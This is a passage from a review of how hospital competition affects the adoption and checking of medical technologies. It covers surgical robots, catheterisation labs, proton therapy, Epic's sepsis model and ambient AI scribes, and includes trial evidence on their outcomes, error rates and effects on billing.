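Shared local conditions cannot easily explain this finding, because the wealth, surgeons and sales visits that neighbours have in common should make their choices more alike. Some other possible explanations have little to do with rivalry. For example, two hospitals under one owner may need only one robot between them, and a small hospital beside a large one may refer its prostate patients there.

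The timing models of Reinganum and of Fudenberg and Tirole predict something like the Florida result, since the second firm to adopt gains less than the first. A hospital that hurries to buy before its rivals does so when none of them has a robot, so a study of whether hospitals follow a neighbour that already has one would miss this effect of competition. If the first buyer in a market had hurried in this way, such a study could even find that its robot deterred neighbouring hospitals from buying.

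Li and colleagues' result requires a different motive. A hospital would have to lose more by being the only one without a robot than it would gain by being the only one to have one. That is plausible if surgeons or patients leave a hospital that looks out of date.

### Competitive markets

Wright, Tergas and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status*, looked at the whole market instead of the nearest neighbour. Their data covered 221,637 patients at 1,370 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. Each patient had one of five operations, to remove the prostate, the uterus, the ovaries, or all or part of a kidney. They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares. With shares in per cent, the HHI is 10,000 for a market with one hospital and 1,000 for a market with ten equal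 hospitals, so a lower number means more competition.

Patients in competitive markets were more likely to have a robotic operation. For prostatectomy, the likelihood was 2.2 times as high in moderately competitive markets as in uncompetitive ones, and 2.6 times as high in highly competitive ones. For removal of the uterus, the ratios were 3.8 and 5.3. But when Wright and colleagues looked only at hospitals that had performed robotic surgery, the link with competition disappeared. This suggests that competition influences whether a hospital gets a robot but has little to do with how much the hospital uses it.

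The researchers did not observe the purchases, so they could not tell which hospitals bought first or who was responding to whom. Competitive markets also tend to be large cities, so Dranove and colleagues' objection about market size applies here too. Hospitals' profits explain little, because they were linked to robotic surgery only for partial removal of a kidney.

The link with competition also doesn't appear in every study. *Hospital robotic use for colorectal cancer care* covers 159 Florida hospitals from 2013 to 2015 and found that robotic surgery for bowel cancer was associated with income per head in the surrounding community, but not with hospital competition. Li and colleagues did not adjust for income, and neighbouring hospitals usually draw on communities with similar incomes.

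### How a robot changes the number of patients

Surgical robots give hospitals a competitive advantage only if they attract patients, some of whom would otherwise have gone to rivals. *The association between diffusion of the surgical robot and radical prostatectomy rates* (Makarov, Yu and colleagues, 2011) compared the number of prostatectomies at 554 hospitals in seven states in 2001 and 2005. The 67 hospitals that had bought a robot by 2005 performed on average 29 more operations a year than in 2001, and the other 487 performed about 5 fewer. Together the buyers gained roughly 1,950 operations a year and the rest lost roughly 2,340, while the total hardly changed.

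Those figures look like business stealing, but the hospitals that bought robots may have been growing anyway. For instance, a well-known surgeon may bring in new patients and also persuade the hospital to buy a robot.

Horn and colleagues handle this problem better. They used the 1998 to 2015 hospital records of everyone aged 65 or over in Original Medicare, the part of Medicare that lets patients go to any participating hospital. Their main sample had 2,261 hospitals, about half of which bought a surgical robot. They dated the purchases using archived copies of Intuitive Surgical's website for the early years and a national hospital survey from 2005 onwards.

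Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at hospitals that bought a robot with the change over the same years at hospitals that did not have one. As an invented example, suppose one hospital went from 10 prostatectomies a year to 16 after buying a robot, while a hospital without one went from 10 to 8 over the same period. Without the robot, the first hospital would presumably also have fallen to 8, so the robot doubled its number. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the increase at 60%.

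Buyers tended to be larger and more urban, and more of them were teaching hospitals. These differences do not distort the comparison if they stay constant, because the method compares only how each hospital changed over time. It also allows for national trends. Over these years, for example, doctors increasingly chose to monitor slow-growing prostate cancers instead of operating, and the number of Medicare prostatectomies fell by 32%.

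The method assumes that, without robots, the two groups' numbers would have changed at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but Horn and colleagues checked whether the groups had followed similar trends before the purchases and found only small differences. They also dropped the hospitals that never bought a robot and compared early buyers with late ones, which made the effect smaller but still large. These checks would not detect the influence of a star surgeon hired in the same year a hospital bought its robot.

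Horn and colleagues report their results in log points, a measure of proportional change in which 69 log points is almost exactly a doubling. They estimated the effect on hospitals, then repeated the calculation for 306 regions within which patients tend to stay for specialist care.

| | Effect on a hospital when it buys a robot | Effect on a region when all its hospitals buy one |
|---|---|---|
| **Prostate cancer admissions** | 59 log points (80%) | 28 log points (32%) |
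| **Prostatectomies** | 69 log points (99%) | 34 log points (40%) |

Regional totals rose, so robots did more than move patients from one local hospital to another. They led some men to have surgery who would otherwise have gone without it. But the regional effects were just under half as large as the hospital effects in log points, so much of a buyer's gain came from other hospitals nearby. The difference between the columns corresponds to s, the business taken from a rival, in the example of two hospitals and a validation.

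A robot brought the average hospital only about eight extra Medicare prostate cancer patients a year, though this was a large percentage increase. The effect grew from about 19% more admissions in the year of purchase to 108% more from the third year onwards.

*Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan* reports a similar rise at Japanese hospitals, though its data could not show where the patients came from. It cites earlier Japanese evidence that hospitals without a robot went longer between prostatectomies once a nearby hospital had one.

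Horn and colleagues found that hospitals with a robot draw patients away from those without one, which gives those without one a motive to buy. They did not test whether a rival's purchase makes a hospital buy. Kibler's result suggests that hospitals with this motive may still decide that the remaining patients are too few to pay for another machine.

Whether a medical arms race does harm depends partly on who the extra patients are. Horn and colleagues found that the extra prostatectomy patients were about four years younger than the men whom the hospital would have treated anyway, and had fewer chronic illnesses. Across whole regions, they detected no increase in operations on men aged 75 or over. They therefore found no sign of the worst outcome, in which hospitals keep an expensive machine busy by operating on frail old men who would probably die of something else before the cancer troubled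 them.

That finding does not show that the extra operations were worthwhile. Medicare's records omit the stage of the cancer, so some of these younger men may have had early cancers that doctors could safely have monitored. The operation can cause incontinence and sexual dysfunction, which younger men live with for longer.

Patients could have benefited from moving to hospitals that bought robots, because large teaching hospitals were the most likely buyers and usually have better outcomes. But if small hospitals also buy robots, each surgical team gets less practice, which could harm patients. Robinson and Luft had the same worry about duplicated services. Horn and colleagues found no significant shift of patients towards larger or teaching hospitals.

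### Cardiac technology

Before the robot, economists studied cardiac catheterisation laboratories, where doctors pass a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart to examine or treat it. *Managed Care Competition and the Adoption of Hospital Technology* (Bokhari, 2008) followed US general hospitals from 1985 to 1995 and estimated the chance each year that a hospital without a laboratory would open one. The study focused mainly on health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that steer members to selected hospitals and bargain with those hospitals for discounts. The average number of HMOs in a market rose from 4.6 to 9.9 over the period.

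A hospital was less likely to open a laboratory where HMOs insured more of the population, presumably because their bargaining made the investment less profitable. A larger number of competing HMOs made a hospital more likely to open one if few neighbouring hospitals had a laboratory, but less likely once the number of neighbours with laboratories passed a certain point. Bokhari suggests that competing insurers want to offer their members well-equipped hospitals, but that a hospital has to give bigger discounts to join a network that already has many of them.

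How a hospital responds to competition may therefore depend on how far a technology has spread and on who pays for it. This might be one reason studies of robots disagree, since Li and colleagues observed only the robot's early years.

Bokhari also reviews older work in which competition hastened adoption. Hamilton and McManus (2005), for example, found that fertility clinics with competitors offered a new sperm-injection technique earlier than those without. Vogt (1998) studied MRI scanners in towns with two hospitals and found a pattern consistent with preemption, whereas Schmidt-Dengler attributed more to business stealing.

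Technology can spread fast without competition for patients. Avdic, Lagerqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Provider responses to market entry under competing health technologies*, studied heart patients in Sweden, who cannot choose their hospital. Catheterisation laboratories multiplied rapidly when the authorities lifted restrictions on heart attack treatment. After a hospital opened one, patients whose condition called for heart surgery became more likely to receive the catheter treatment, and adverse outcomes rose among some patients. A hospital may therefore use a new technology on the wrong patients even if it has nothing to gain by attracting more of them.

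### Fixed prices in the English NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) pays hospitals a fixed national price for each treatment, and patients pay nothing when they receive it. Since 2006 the government has encouraged patients to choose their hospital, so that hospitals would compete on quality. *Effect of patient choice and hospital competition on service configuration* (Aggarwal, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) mapped the homes and hospitals of 19,256 men who had prostatectomies between 2010 and 2014. About one in three bypassed their nearest centre. The men had no good measures of surgical quality to guide them, and were drawn to centres that had robots or well-known surgeons.

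At the start of 2010, 65 centres performed the operation, and 12 of them had an established robotic service. Ten of those 12 gained significantly more patients from other areas than they lost, while two had a net loss. Among the other 53 centres, 13 had a net gain and 35 a net loss. By the end of 2014, 39 of the 55 centres still open had a robot, as did 42 of the 49 open in 2017. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that centres bought robots to protect their share of patients. A centre that lost patients could fall below the minimum number of operations that national policy required, so centres may have thought they needed a robot to stay open.

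The researchers measured competition by counting the centres within an hour's drive of each patient. A centre would score 0 if every man near it could reach only that one, and 0.9 if each could reach ten. Of the 17 centres in the highest-scoring quarter, 7 had an established robotic service, compared with 5 of the other 48. Six of the 17 had closed by the end of 2014, compared with 4 of the other 48. By 2017, 16 centres had closed, none of which had introduced robotic prostatectomy, according to *Surgical cancer centres invest heavily*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

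These patterns fit a race, but Aggarwal and colleagues only compared proportions. They did not adjust for hospital size or surgeons' reputations, either of which could both lead a hospital to buy a robot and attract patients. The closures do not prove that buying a robot kept a centre open, because managers who expected to close a service would have been unlikely to buy one. Competition may also have benefited patients. *Impact of patient choice and hospital competition on patient outcomes* notes that men who had prostate surgery in areas with more centres were less likely to return as emergencies within 30 days.

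*The diffusion of robotic surgery* (Maynou, Pearson and colleagues, 2022) points to pressure from inside the hospital. It covers 173 English hospitals that performed prostatectomies between 2000 and 2018. Surgeons used a robot for 5% of these operations in 2006 and 88% in 2018. *Robotic-assisted surgery for prostatectomy* (Kuklinski, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) reports a slower rise in Germany, from 3% in 2008 to 46% in 2018.

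The best predictor of whether a hospital in England bought a robot was its number of urologists, the specialists who perform the operation. Each additional urologist raised a hospital's rate of adoption by about 50%. Hospitals that bought a robot had an average of 3.5 urologists in the year of purchase, compared with 1.3 at those that never did. Hospitals in wealthier areas also tended to buy sooner, though the evidence for this was weaker. Maynou and colleagues think that larger groups of urologists had more bargaining power. Robinson and Luft similarly described American doctors pressing hospitals for equipment. However, hospitals with more urologists may simply have more prostate patients.

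Maynou and colleagues did not include a measure of competition in their analysis, so they could not compare the influence of urologists with that of rival hospitals. The two influences might be connected if urologists argued for buying a robot by pointing out that a nearby hospital had one.

### Buying and checking

None of these studies measures how carefully hospitals checked the technology they bought. The data show when a hospital got a robot or how many operations it performed, but not how long its surgeons trained, whether it tried the robot on a few cases first, or whether it tracked complications. The studies are therefore evidence about whether rivalry speeds adoption, but they cannot establish that rivalry makes hospitals less careful.

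The English data come closest to showing how carefully hospitals bought robots. An NHS hospital that wanted one had to write a business case and get approval from its board and the local body that paid for care. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, recommended robots only for centres that would perform at least 150 robotic prostatectomies a year. Maynou and colleagues found 53 hospitals using robots for prostatectomy, of which 24 never performed that many in a year.

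This does not prove that hospitals raced carelessly to buy robots. NICE's threshold was a non-binding test of value for money, and many hospitals already had their robots when it appeared. Hospitals in a city with several robots also share its patients, which can leave each hospital short of 150 even if it planned carefully. But formal approval evidently did not prevent many purchases that NICE would have advised against.

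A check at the time of purchase may also miss how a hospital later uses the machine. English hospitals that performed more robotic prostatectomies went on to do more robotic abdominal surgery. *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* reports that surgeons in Michigan could largely decide for themselves which operations to perform with a robot. For many of the common operations there, little or no evidence suggested that the robot was safer or more effective than other methods. A hospital that buys a general-purpose AI model for one task faces a similar problem when its staff start using it for others.

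The robot is a poor guide to how much a hospital could save by skipping checks on AI. A robot costs $2 million, so the purchase is the main obstacle and skipping an evaluation would save relatively little. A hospital may be able to switch on an AI tool through its existing EHR, in which case validation and monitoring make up much more of the total cost and delay.

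## Trials and validations that came after adoption

Hospitals had been buying surgical robots for ten years before anyone began a randomised trial of robotic against open prostatectomy. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from a difference in patients. Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer, proton therapy and ambient scribes were also adopted first and tested in trials later. Early adopters were betting on the results of those trials, which varied widely between technologies.

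### Robotic and open prostate surgery

*Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy* (Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) reports the first trial, which enrolled 326 men at a hospital in Brisbane, Australia, between August 2010 and November 2014 and assigned half to each operation. Surgeons elsewhere kept adopting the robot before the results were published. In England, the share of prostatectomies done with a robot rose from 25% in 2010–11 to 63% in 2014–15, according to *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery*.

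The men answered questionnaires scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better function. Twelve weeks after surgery, urinary function averaged 83.8 in the open group and 82.5 in the robotic group, and sexual function averaged 35.0 and 38.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. Pathologists found cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue in 10% of the open group and 15% of the robotic group, but the trial was too small to interpret this difference. Complications were less common with robotic surgery, affecting 2% of men during the operation and 4% afterwards, compared with 8% and 9% for open surgery. Yaxley and colleagues advised patients to choose an experienced surgeon they trusted rather than choose by technique.

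Two years after surgery, the groups' average scores were still almost identical, at about 91 for urinary function and 46 for sexual function. Blood tests suggested that the cancer had returned in 9% of the open group and 3% of the robotic group, but the researchers urged caution because doctors had not followed a standard plan for further treatment. medwireNews' *Equivalent outcomes for robot-assisted and open radical prostatectomy* (2018) quotes the researchers as saying that surgeons had adopted the robot widely "without previous validation of improved outcomes".

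A second randomised comparison, from São Paulo, came years later. Moretti and Reis (2024), in *Robotic versus open radical Prostatectomy*, point out how hard it is to randomise patients once the technology is widespread, as it is in the US and Europe. A man who can have the robotic operation at the next hospital has little reason to accept random assignment. Early adoption can therefore make the missing evidence harder to collect later. Matalani, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally invasive radical prostatectomy versus open radical prostatectomy*, pooled randomised trials that compared robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery with open surgery. Patients lost less blood and had fewer complications after the minimally invasive operations, while continence, erections and cancer control were similar.

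Robot-assisted bladder removal also spread before the RAZOR trial reported its results in 2018. *Robot-assisted radical cystectomy versus open radical cystectomy in patients with bladder cancer* describes the trial, which compared robot-assisted with open surgery at 15 US centres. Two years after surgery, about 72% of patients in each group were alive without the cancer having progressed. *Radical Cystectomy in England from 2013 to 2019 on 12,644 patients* shows that, by the time RAZOR reported, the robot's share of these operations in England had risen from 11% to 36% in four years. It reached 40% the next year.

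Use of the robot kept growing after the Brisbane results. In Japan its share of prostate cancer operations rose from 61% in 2016 to 81% in 2020 and 94.5% in 2024, according to *Disproportionate expansion of radical prostatectomy among older men in Japan*. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg it rose from 34% in 2017 to 61% in 2021, according to *Incidence, therapy, and prognosis of prostate cancer in Baden–Württemberg*. Surgeons who already had a robot had no reason to give it up after a finding of equal function, and the lower blood loss was a modest reason to keep it.

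A trial of experienced surgeons can also miss how the first patients fared. The Baden-Württemberg registry recorded cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue in 34.8% of robotic operations in 2013, which was worse than the average for all techniques. By 2017 the figure had fallen to 22.8%. The mix of patients may have changed, but the more obvious explanation is that surgeons were learning a new method. Hospitals that adopted the method early would have done more of that learning on their own patients.

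A different concern is the growth in surgery on older men in Japan. Robotic prostatectomies on men aged 80 or over rose from 104 in 2016 to 1,261 in 2024. All prostatectomies in that age group grew about sevenfold, while the total for all ages grew by about a third. An ageing population can explain only part of the growth among older men. In the US, Horn and colleagues had found no increase among men aged 75 or over when a region's hospitals bought robots.

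### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

Surgeons treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the uterus, the cervix and some surrounding tissue. From about 2006, US surgeons increasingly operated through small incisions, mostly with a robot, and between 2010 and 2013 about half of patients had this form of the operation. They lost less blood and went home sooner than women who had open surgery, and studies that looked back over hospital records had mostly found that they lived as long.

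Pedro Ramirez and colleagues tested this in the LACC trial (Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer) at 33 hospitals worldwide. They had planned to enrol 740 women, but stopped at 631 when the trial's safety committee saw more recurrences and deaths in the keyhole group. In 2018 they reported that 91.2% of the keyhole group were alive and free of cancer after three years, compared with 97.1% of the open group. Their final analysis, in 2024, put survival after four and a half years at 90.6% for the keyhole group and 96.2% for the open group, or about one additional death for every 18 women who had keyhole surgery.

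Alexander Melamed and colleagues found a similar gap in US cancer records from 2010 to 2013. Within four years, 9.1% of women had died after keyhole surgery, compared with 5.3% after open surgery. They also found that survival among US women having the operation was stable before 2006 and then began to decline.

Hardly any hospital could have discovered this by checking its own results. At LACC's rates, a hospital that did ten of these operations a year would expect about one extra death every two years, which it could not distinguish from chance. Local validation works for a sepsis score because a hospital has thousands of encounters and learns the outcome within days. For harms that are uncommon and slow to appear, a hospital depends instead on trials or on records pooled across many hospitals.

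This time, US guidelines made open surgery the standard approach, and many surgeons went back to it. Nobody has established why the keyhole operation did worse. Surgeons suspect that the instrument used to move the uterus, or the gas that inflates the abdomen, spreads tumour cells. Only about 16% of the keyhole operations in LACC used a robot, so it was still possible to argue that robotic surgery was different. Researchers started two further trials, RACC (led from Sweden) and ROCC (in the US), to compare robotic and open surgery directly.

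### Proton therapy

The X-rays used in ordinary radiotherapy pass through the body, whereas protons release most of their energy at a chosen depth and largely spare the tissue beyond it. Doctors hoped this would reduce bowel damage in prostate cancer treatment. A proton centre can cost well over $100 million. About ten US centres were treating patients with protons when Jason Efstathiou and colleagues began enrolling men in the PARTIQoL trial in 2012, and more than 40 were by the time they reported in 2024.

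A trial randomly assigned 450 men with early prostate cancer to protons or to modern X-ray treatment, which shapes the beam around the tumour. Bowel function was the same in both groups after two years, and each treatment had controlled the cancer in about 93% of men after five years. COMPPARE, a larger US study, mainly compares men who had already chosen a treatment in consultation with their doctors. This makes it easier to recruit patients in a country with dozens of proton centres, but men who travel to one may be wealthier or healthier than other men, so any difference in results is harder to interpret.

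Protons have done better against some other cancers. At MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, Steven Lin and colleagues randomised patients with oesophageal cancer and found that those who had X-rays suffered about 2.3 times the burden of serious side effects, though they survived as long as those who had protons. In a trial of 440 people with throat cancer, Steven Frank and colleagues found that 91% of the proton group and 81% of the X-ray group were alive after five years, though the rate of cancer progression did not differ significantly between the groups. If every hospital had waited for these results before building proton centres, the trials could not have been run, and patients with throat cancer would have gone without a treatment that now appears to save lives.

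The same machine therefore turned out to be useful for one disease but only added expense for another. A hospital that built a centre because of demand from prostate patients can use it to treat other cancers, but a hospital with a poor single-purpose tool can't repurpose it in this way.

### Epic's sepsis model

AI tools can reach hundreds of hospitals much faster than physical machines can. Hundreds of US hospitals already had Epic's first sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published the Michigan validation. The model's low accuracy attracted the most attention, but how often it identified patients whom doctors had not treated promptly bears more directly on whether it was worth having. Among the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. Most of its other correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already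 treating.

The validation needed no new data. The Michigan team compared scores the software had already calculated with records the hospital already kept, so any large customer could in principle have done it in 2019. Cost explains some of the delay, and so does the lack of any reward. When one hospital publishes such a result, all of Epic's other customers can use it, so each can hope that another will do the work. Economists call this free riding, and it occurs whether or not the hospitals compete for patients.

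The rebuilt model, again, was in hundreds of hospitals before Wong, Currey and colleagues published their evaluation of four systems. This time the hospitals that had switched without waiting had, on the whole, chosen well. A hospital that waited would have kept using a poor model for longer, unless it was also checking the model it already had.

### Time saved by ambient scribes

Ambient scribes are the clearest recent case of an AI tool being widely adopted before any randomised trials were published. By June 2025, nearly two-thirds of US hospitals on Epic's records system belonged to health systems that had adopted a scribe or were installing one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). The first two randomised trials came out later that year.

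The larger trial ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from November 2024 to January 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that researchers assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to use Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Time spent on notes fell 9.5% more with Nabla than with usual note-writing. With DAX the difference was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Doctors used either scribe in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted the effect. Both groups of scribe users reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, but they knew they had the tool, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm these findings. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the lead author, Paul Lukac, calls it the first randomised trial of whether scribes deliver their promised benefits.

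*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the other trial, which involved 66 clinicians at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system. Three groups received a scribe called Abridge on different dates, in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. After removing some extreme values, the researchers found that time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The apparent saving in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction. Everyone in the trial had volunteered, completed the training and owned an Apple device, so the results may overstate the benefit for less willing colleagues.

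A much larger, non-randomised study found a saving of roughly the same size. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. One of the investigators, Rebecca Mishuris, doubts that such a modest saving can explain the improvement in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Clinicians may value being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard, even if it saves them little time.

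Hospitals that bought early had seen more impressive numbers. In the simulated consultations of *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut documentation time by 69%. Clinicians' own estimates were also high. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians said they saved hours a week on records outside the clinic, but the software's logs showed 13.6 minutes a day less on notes, and only among heavier users.

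Comparisons without a control group can overstate the benefit of an AI tool. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites a study of 3,442 doctors whose time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes after they began using a scribe. Over the same period, the time for colleagues without a scribe fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so only 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) of the reduction can be credited to the software.

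Evidence since the trials has not changed the picture much. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which pooled the research, rates the certainty of the time savings as low and finds that another hospital might see no effect on burnout. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, November 2026) summarises a further study in which clinicians spent modestly less time on notes, but the notes became longer. Someone has to read those notes at the next visit, and that reading time would not reduce the AI scribe's measured time savings.

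### Errors in scribes' notes

Reported error rates are about 1% to 3% for scribes built on language models, compared with 7% to 11% for older dictation software, according to *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025). The lower rate is only partly reassuring, because scribes' errors can be harder to notice. Dictation software mishears words, while a scribe may describe an examination that never took place, leave out a symptom, or attribute the doctor's words to the patient. An invented sentence about a normal heart exam can read as fluently as a true one. Topaz and colleagues also cite evidence that the speech recognition scribes rely on makes more mistakes with Black patients' speech than with White patients'.

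They also warn that studies count errors differently. If 2% of notes contain an error, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day will see one about every two or three days. If instead 2% of sentences are wrong, errors occur at random and a note has 30 sentences, about 45% of notes contain at least one error.

Neither trial could measure errors well. At UCLA, doctors rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale, and the averages of 2.7 and 2.8 correspond to "occasionally". The researchers recorded one mild adverse event. The trial, which covered 238 doctors over two months, was far too small to show whether scribes' notes harm patients more or less often than notes that tired doctors write themselves. At Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average accuracy of 4.44 out of 5. This makes continuous checking practical, but a model may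 overlook the same mistakes that another model makes.

Afshar and Baumann also ran into a problem that no test before purchase can solve. The vendor can change the software without telling the hospital, so clinicians may be using a different version of the scribe in week 15 of a trial than in week 2. Their team therefore tests recent usage and documentation figures every two weeks for sudden shifts, and looks for the cause of any it finds. The roll-out has since reached 556 clinicians. Most hospitals have no comparable team, and UW Health built this one around a trial that the hospital and the US National Institutes of Health paid for.

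### Effects on billing

US insurers pay more for visits documented as complex, so an AI scribe that records everything the doctor and patient discussed may raise the bill. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) summarises a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute in which one health system took in $1,004 more a month per clinician. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found that doctors who adopted scribes saw 2.8% more patients a week than those who did not, and that insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims.

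Higher bills may be accurate. Doctors who write notes from memory at night may leave out work they did, in which case the scribe would be correcting an underpayment. Allison Oakes of the data company Trilliant Health, which found more high-priced billing codes at six health systems after they adopted scribes, said in Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that better documentation could be the reason. The Wisconsin data lend this some support. Professional coders rated how well the billed diagnoses matched the notes in a sample of 6,110, and gave notes written with the scribe 6.87 out of 10 and other notes 5.94. However, diagnosis codes do not set the price of a visit, and a note can match its bill while recording more than the patient needed.

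Axios reports that insurers and hospitals in a Peterson working group agreed that billing intensity had risen. Nobody has settled how much of the increase comes from extra care, better records or inflation. Axios also reports that some insurers are already cutting payments or challenging hospitals' coding.

Billing gives a hospital a reason to adopt a scribe that does not depend on competition, since a hospital with no competitor for 100 miles can collect the same $1,004. It also gives the hospital little reason to check carefully whether the scribe exaggerates what happened in a visit. The insurer and the patient bear the cost of any exaggeration, much like the harm e in the example of two hospitals and a validation, at least until an auditor objects.

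### Hospitals that compared products first

Several health systems did test scribes before committing to them. McLeod Health runs seven hospitals in North and South Carolina and has no research department. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) describes how it chose a product in 2024. Hospital staff played patients in 15 scripted visits that included strong accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted one another. Four vendors recorded the same visits and submitted their notes immediately, without editing. A panel of 25 people then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them.

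The first vendor scored 57 points, the second 44 and the third 25, and McLeod dropped the fourth over price and contract terms. The top two then demonstrated their products inside Epic's records system. About 20 doctors watched both demonstrations, and 90% preferred the second-placed vendor for the quality of its notes. Technical reviewers also preferred it because its software could summarise patients' charts and help with billing, and McLeod bought the software. Frost and colleagues had expected an established company to suit them best, but they write that a lesser-known vendor outperformed a prominent competitor.

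Frost and colleagues don't name the companies, but the lesser-known one presumably won the second round. If so, it won on features and fit, after losing the only blinded comparison of what the tool wrote. The vendors' own staff also operated the software in the second round, which made it closer to a sales demonstration than a test. McLeod had planned to try both products side by side with real patients, but its leaders cancelled that once the doctors and the technical reviewers agreed. The comparison it did run still gave McLeod useful evidence of its own to weigh against reputation and other hospitals' purchases. Frost and colleagues name peer adoption as one of the pressures they wanted to resist.

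The pilot that followed was weaker evidence than the simulations. McLeod offered the tool to doctors who were already among the fastest 30% at documentation, and analysed only the 23 of 49 starters who used it enough. Their time per note fell by 28%, but there was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Frost and colleagues project a gain of $2,629 a month per clinician. Only $379 of this would come from more complex billing and the rest from seeing 8.5% more patients, even though the leadership had asked doctors to use the time saved to work less in the evenings. The team did not audit the notes beyond its usual checks.

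Cleveland Clinic, a far larger academic system, also compared several products. It then trained and started more than 4,000 clinicians on the winner in 16 weeks from March 2025 (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). The speed of a launch is therefore poor evidence of whether a hospital checked first. The clinic's monitoring afterwards is less encouraging. The contract set milestones for the number of clinicians starting, and Merlino and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor, report use, satisfaction and help-desk speed, but no error rate.

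### Why the tests came late

Of the technologies above, one shortened lives, two or three made little difference to the outcomes that mattered most, and protons for throat cancer appear to have prolonged lives. A hospital can't use these proportions to predict how its next purchase will turn out, because researchers run trials where they suspect a problem or where a lot of money is at stake, and nobody knows how the many untested technologies would have fared. The cases do show that doctors' enthusiasm was a poor guide to the result, since surgeons liked keyhole hysterectomy as much as they liked the robot.

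The value of waiting for evidence depends on how easily a hospital can reverse its decision to adopt. Surgeons could return to open hysterectomy because they had not forgotten how to do it. AI scribes may be harder to withdraw. After the Wisconsin trial, nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would think about leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away. UW Health has cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and has already taken the savings out of its budget. A hospital in that position could find it hard to withdraw the scribe even after learning of a serious fault.

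US hospitals do compete, but the dates of the trials establish only that nobody tested in time, not that competition was the reason. Surgeons in England adopted the robot well before the results of the Brisbane trial came out, in a health service with fixed prices and national oversight. Clinicians in some English clinics began using scribes without any hospital deciding to buy them. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that began in 2025, when many clinicians were already using scribes informally and pasting the results into patients' records. Vendors had offered them free trials. In this case the sellers were competing, and the clinicians wanted relief from paperwork.

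Another explanation is regulation. Topaz and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not review most scribes because they count as administrative tools. The law requires drug companies to run trials before launch, however fiercely they compete. In UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, Afshar argues that scribes need clinical trials just as new drugs do.

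Rivalry may still have contributed, because a scribe can help a hospital to recruit and keep doctors. At Cleveland Clinic, 60% of users agreed that the tool made them more likely to stay in practice. An administrator who believed it helped keep doctors would hesitate to delay it for a year of testing while a nearby hospital offered it. The trials of scribes cannot show whether competition has this effect, since each took place within a single health system.

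## Studies of competition's effect on quality and checking

Some industries have to record each check they make, so researchers can compare checking in markets with many competitors and markets with few. New York State keeps the result of every vehicle emissions test, and US law requires most mortgage lenders to report which applications they turn down. Hospitals keep no comparable record of how they test technology. The closest substitute is their death rates, which reflect the overall quality of care.

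### Vehicle emissions tests

New York licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test cars for excess pollution. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price. Drivers want to pass, and a satisfied driver may bring the station years of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million computerised tests that 11,423 stations carried out from 2007 to 2010. When a station failed a car, the owner was 11% less likely to return the following year.

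For each additional inspection station within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), a station's pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. About 7% of cars failed, so this increase is equivalent to passing slightly more than one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival seems to have made about three times as much difference as the average one.

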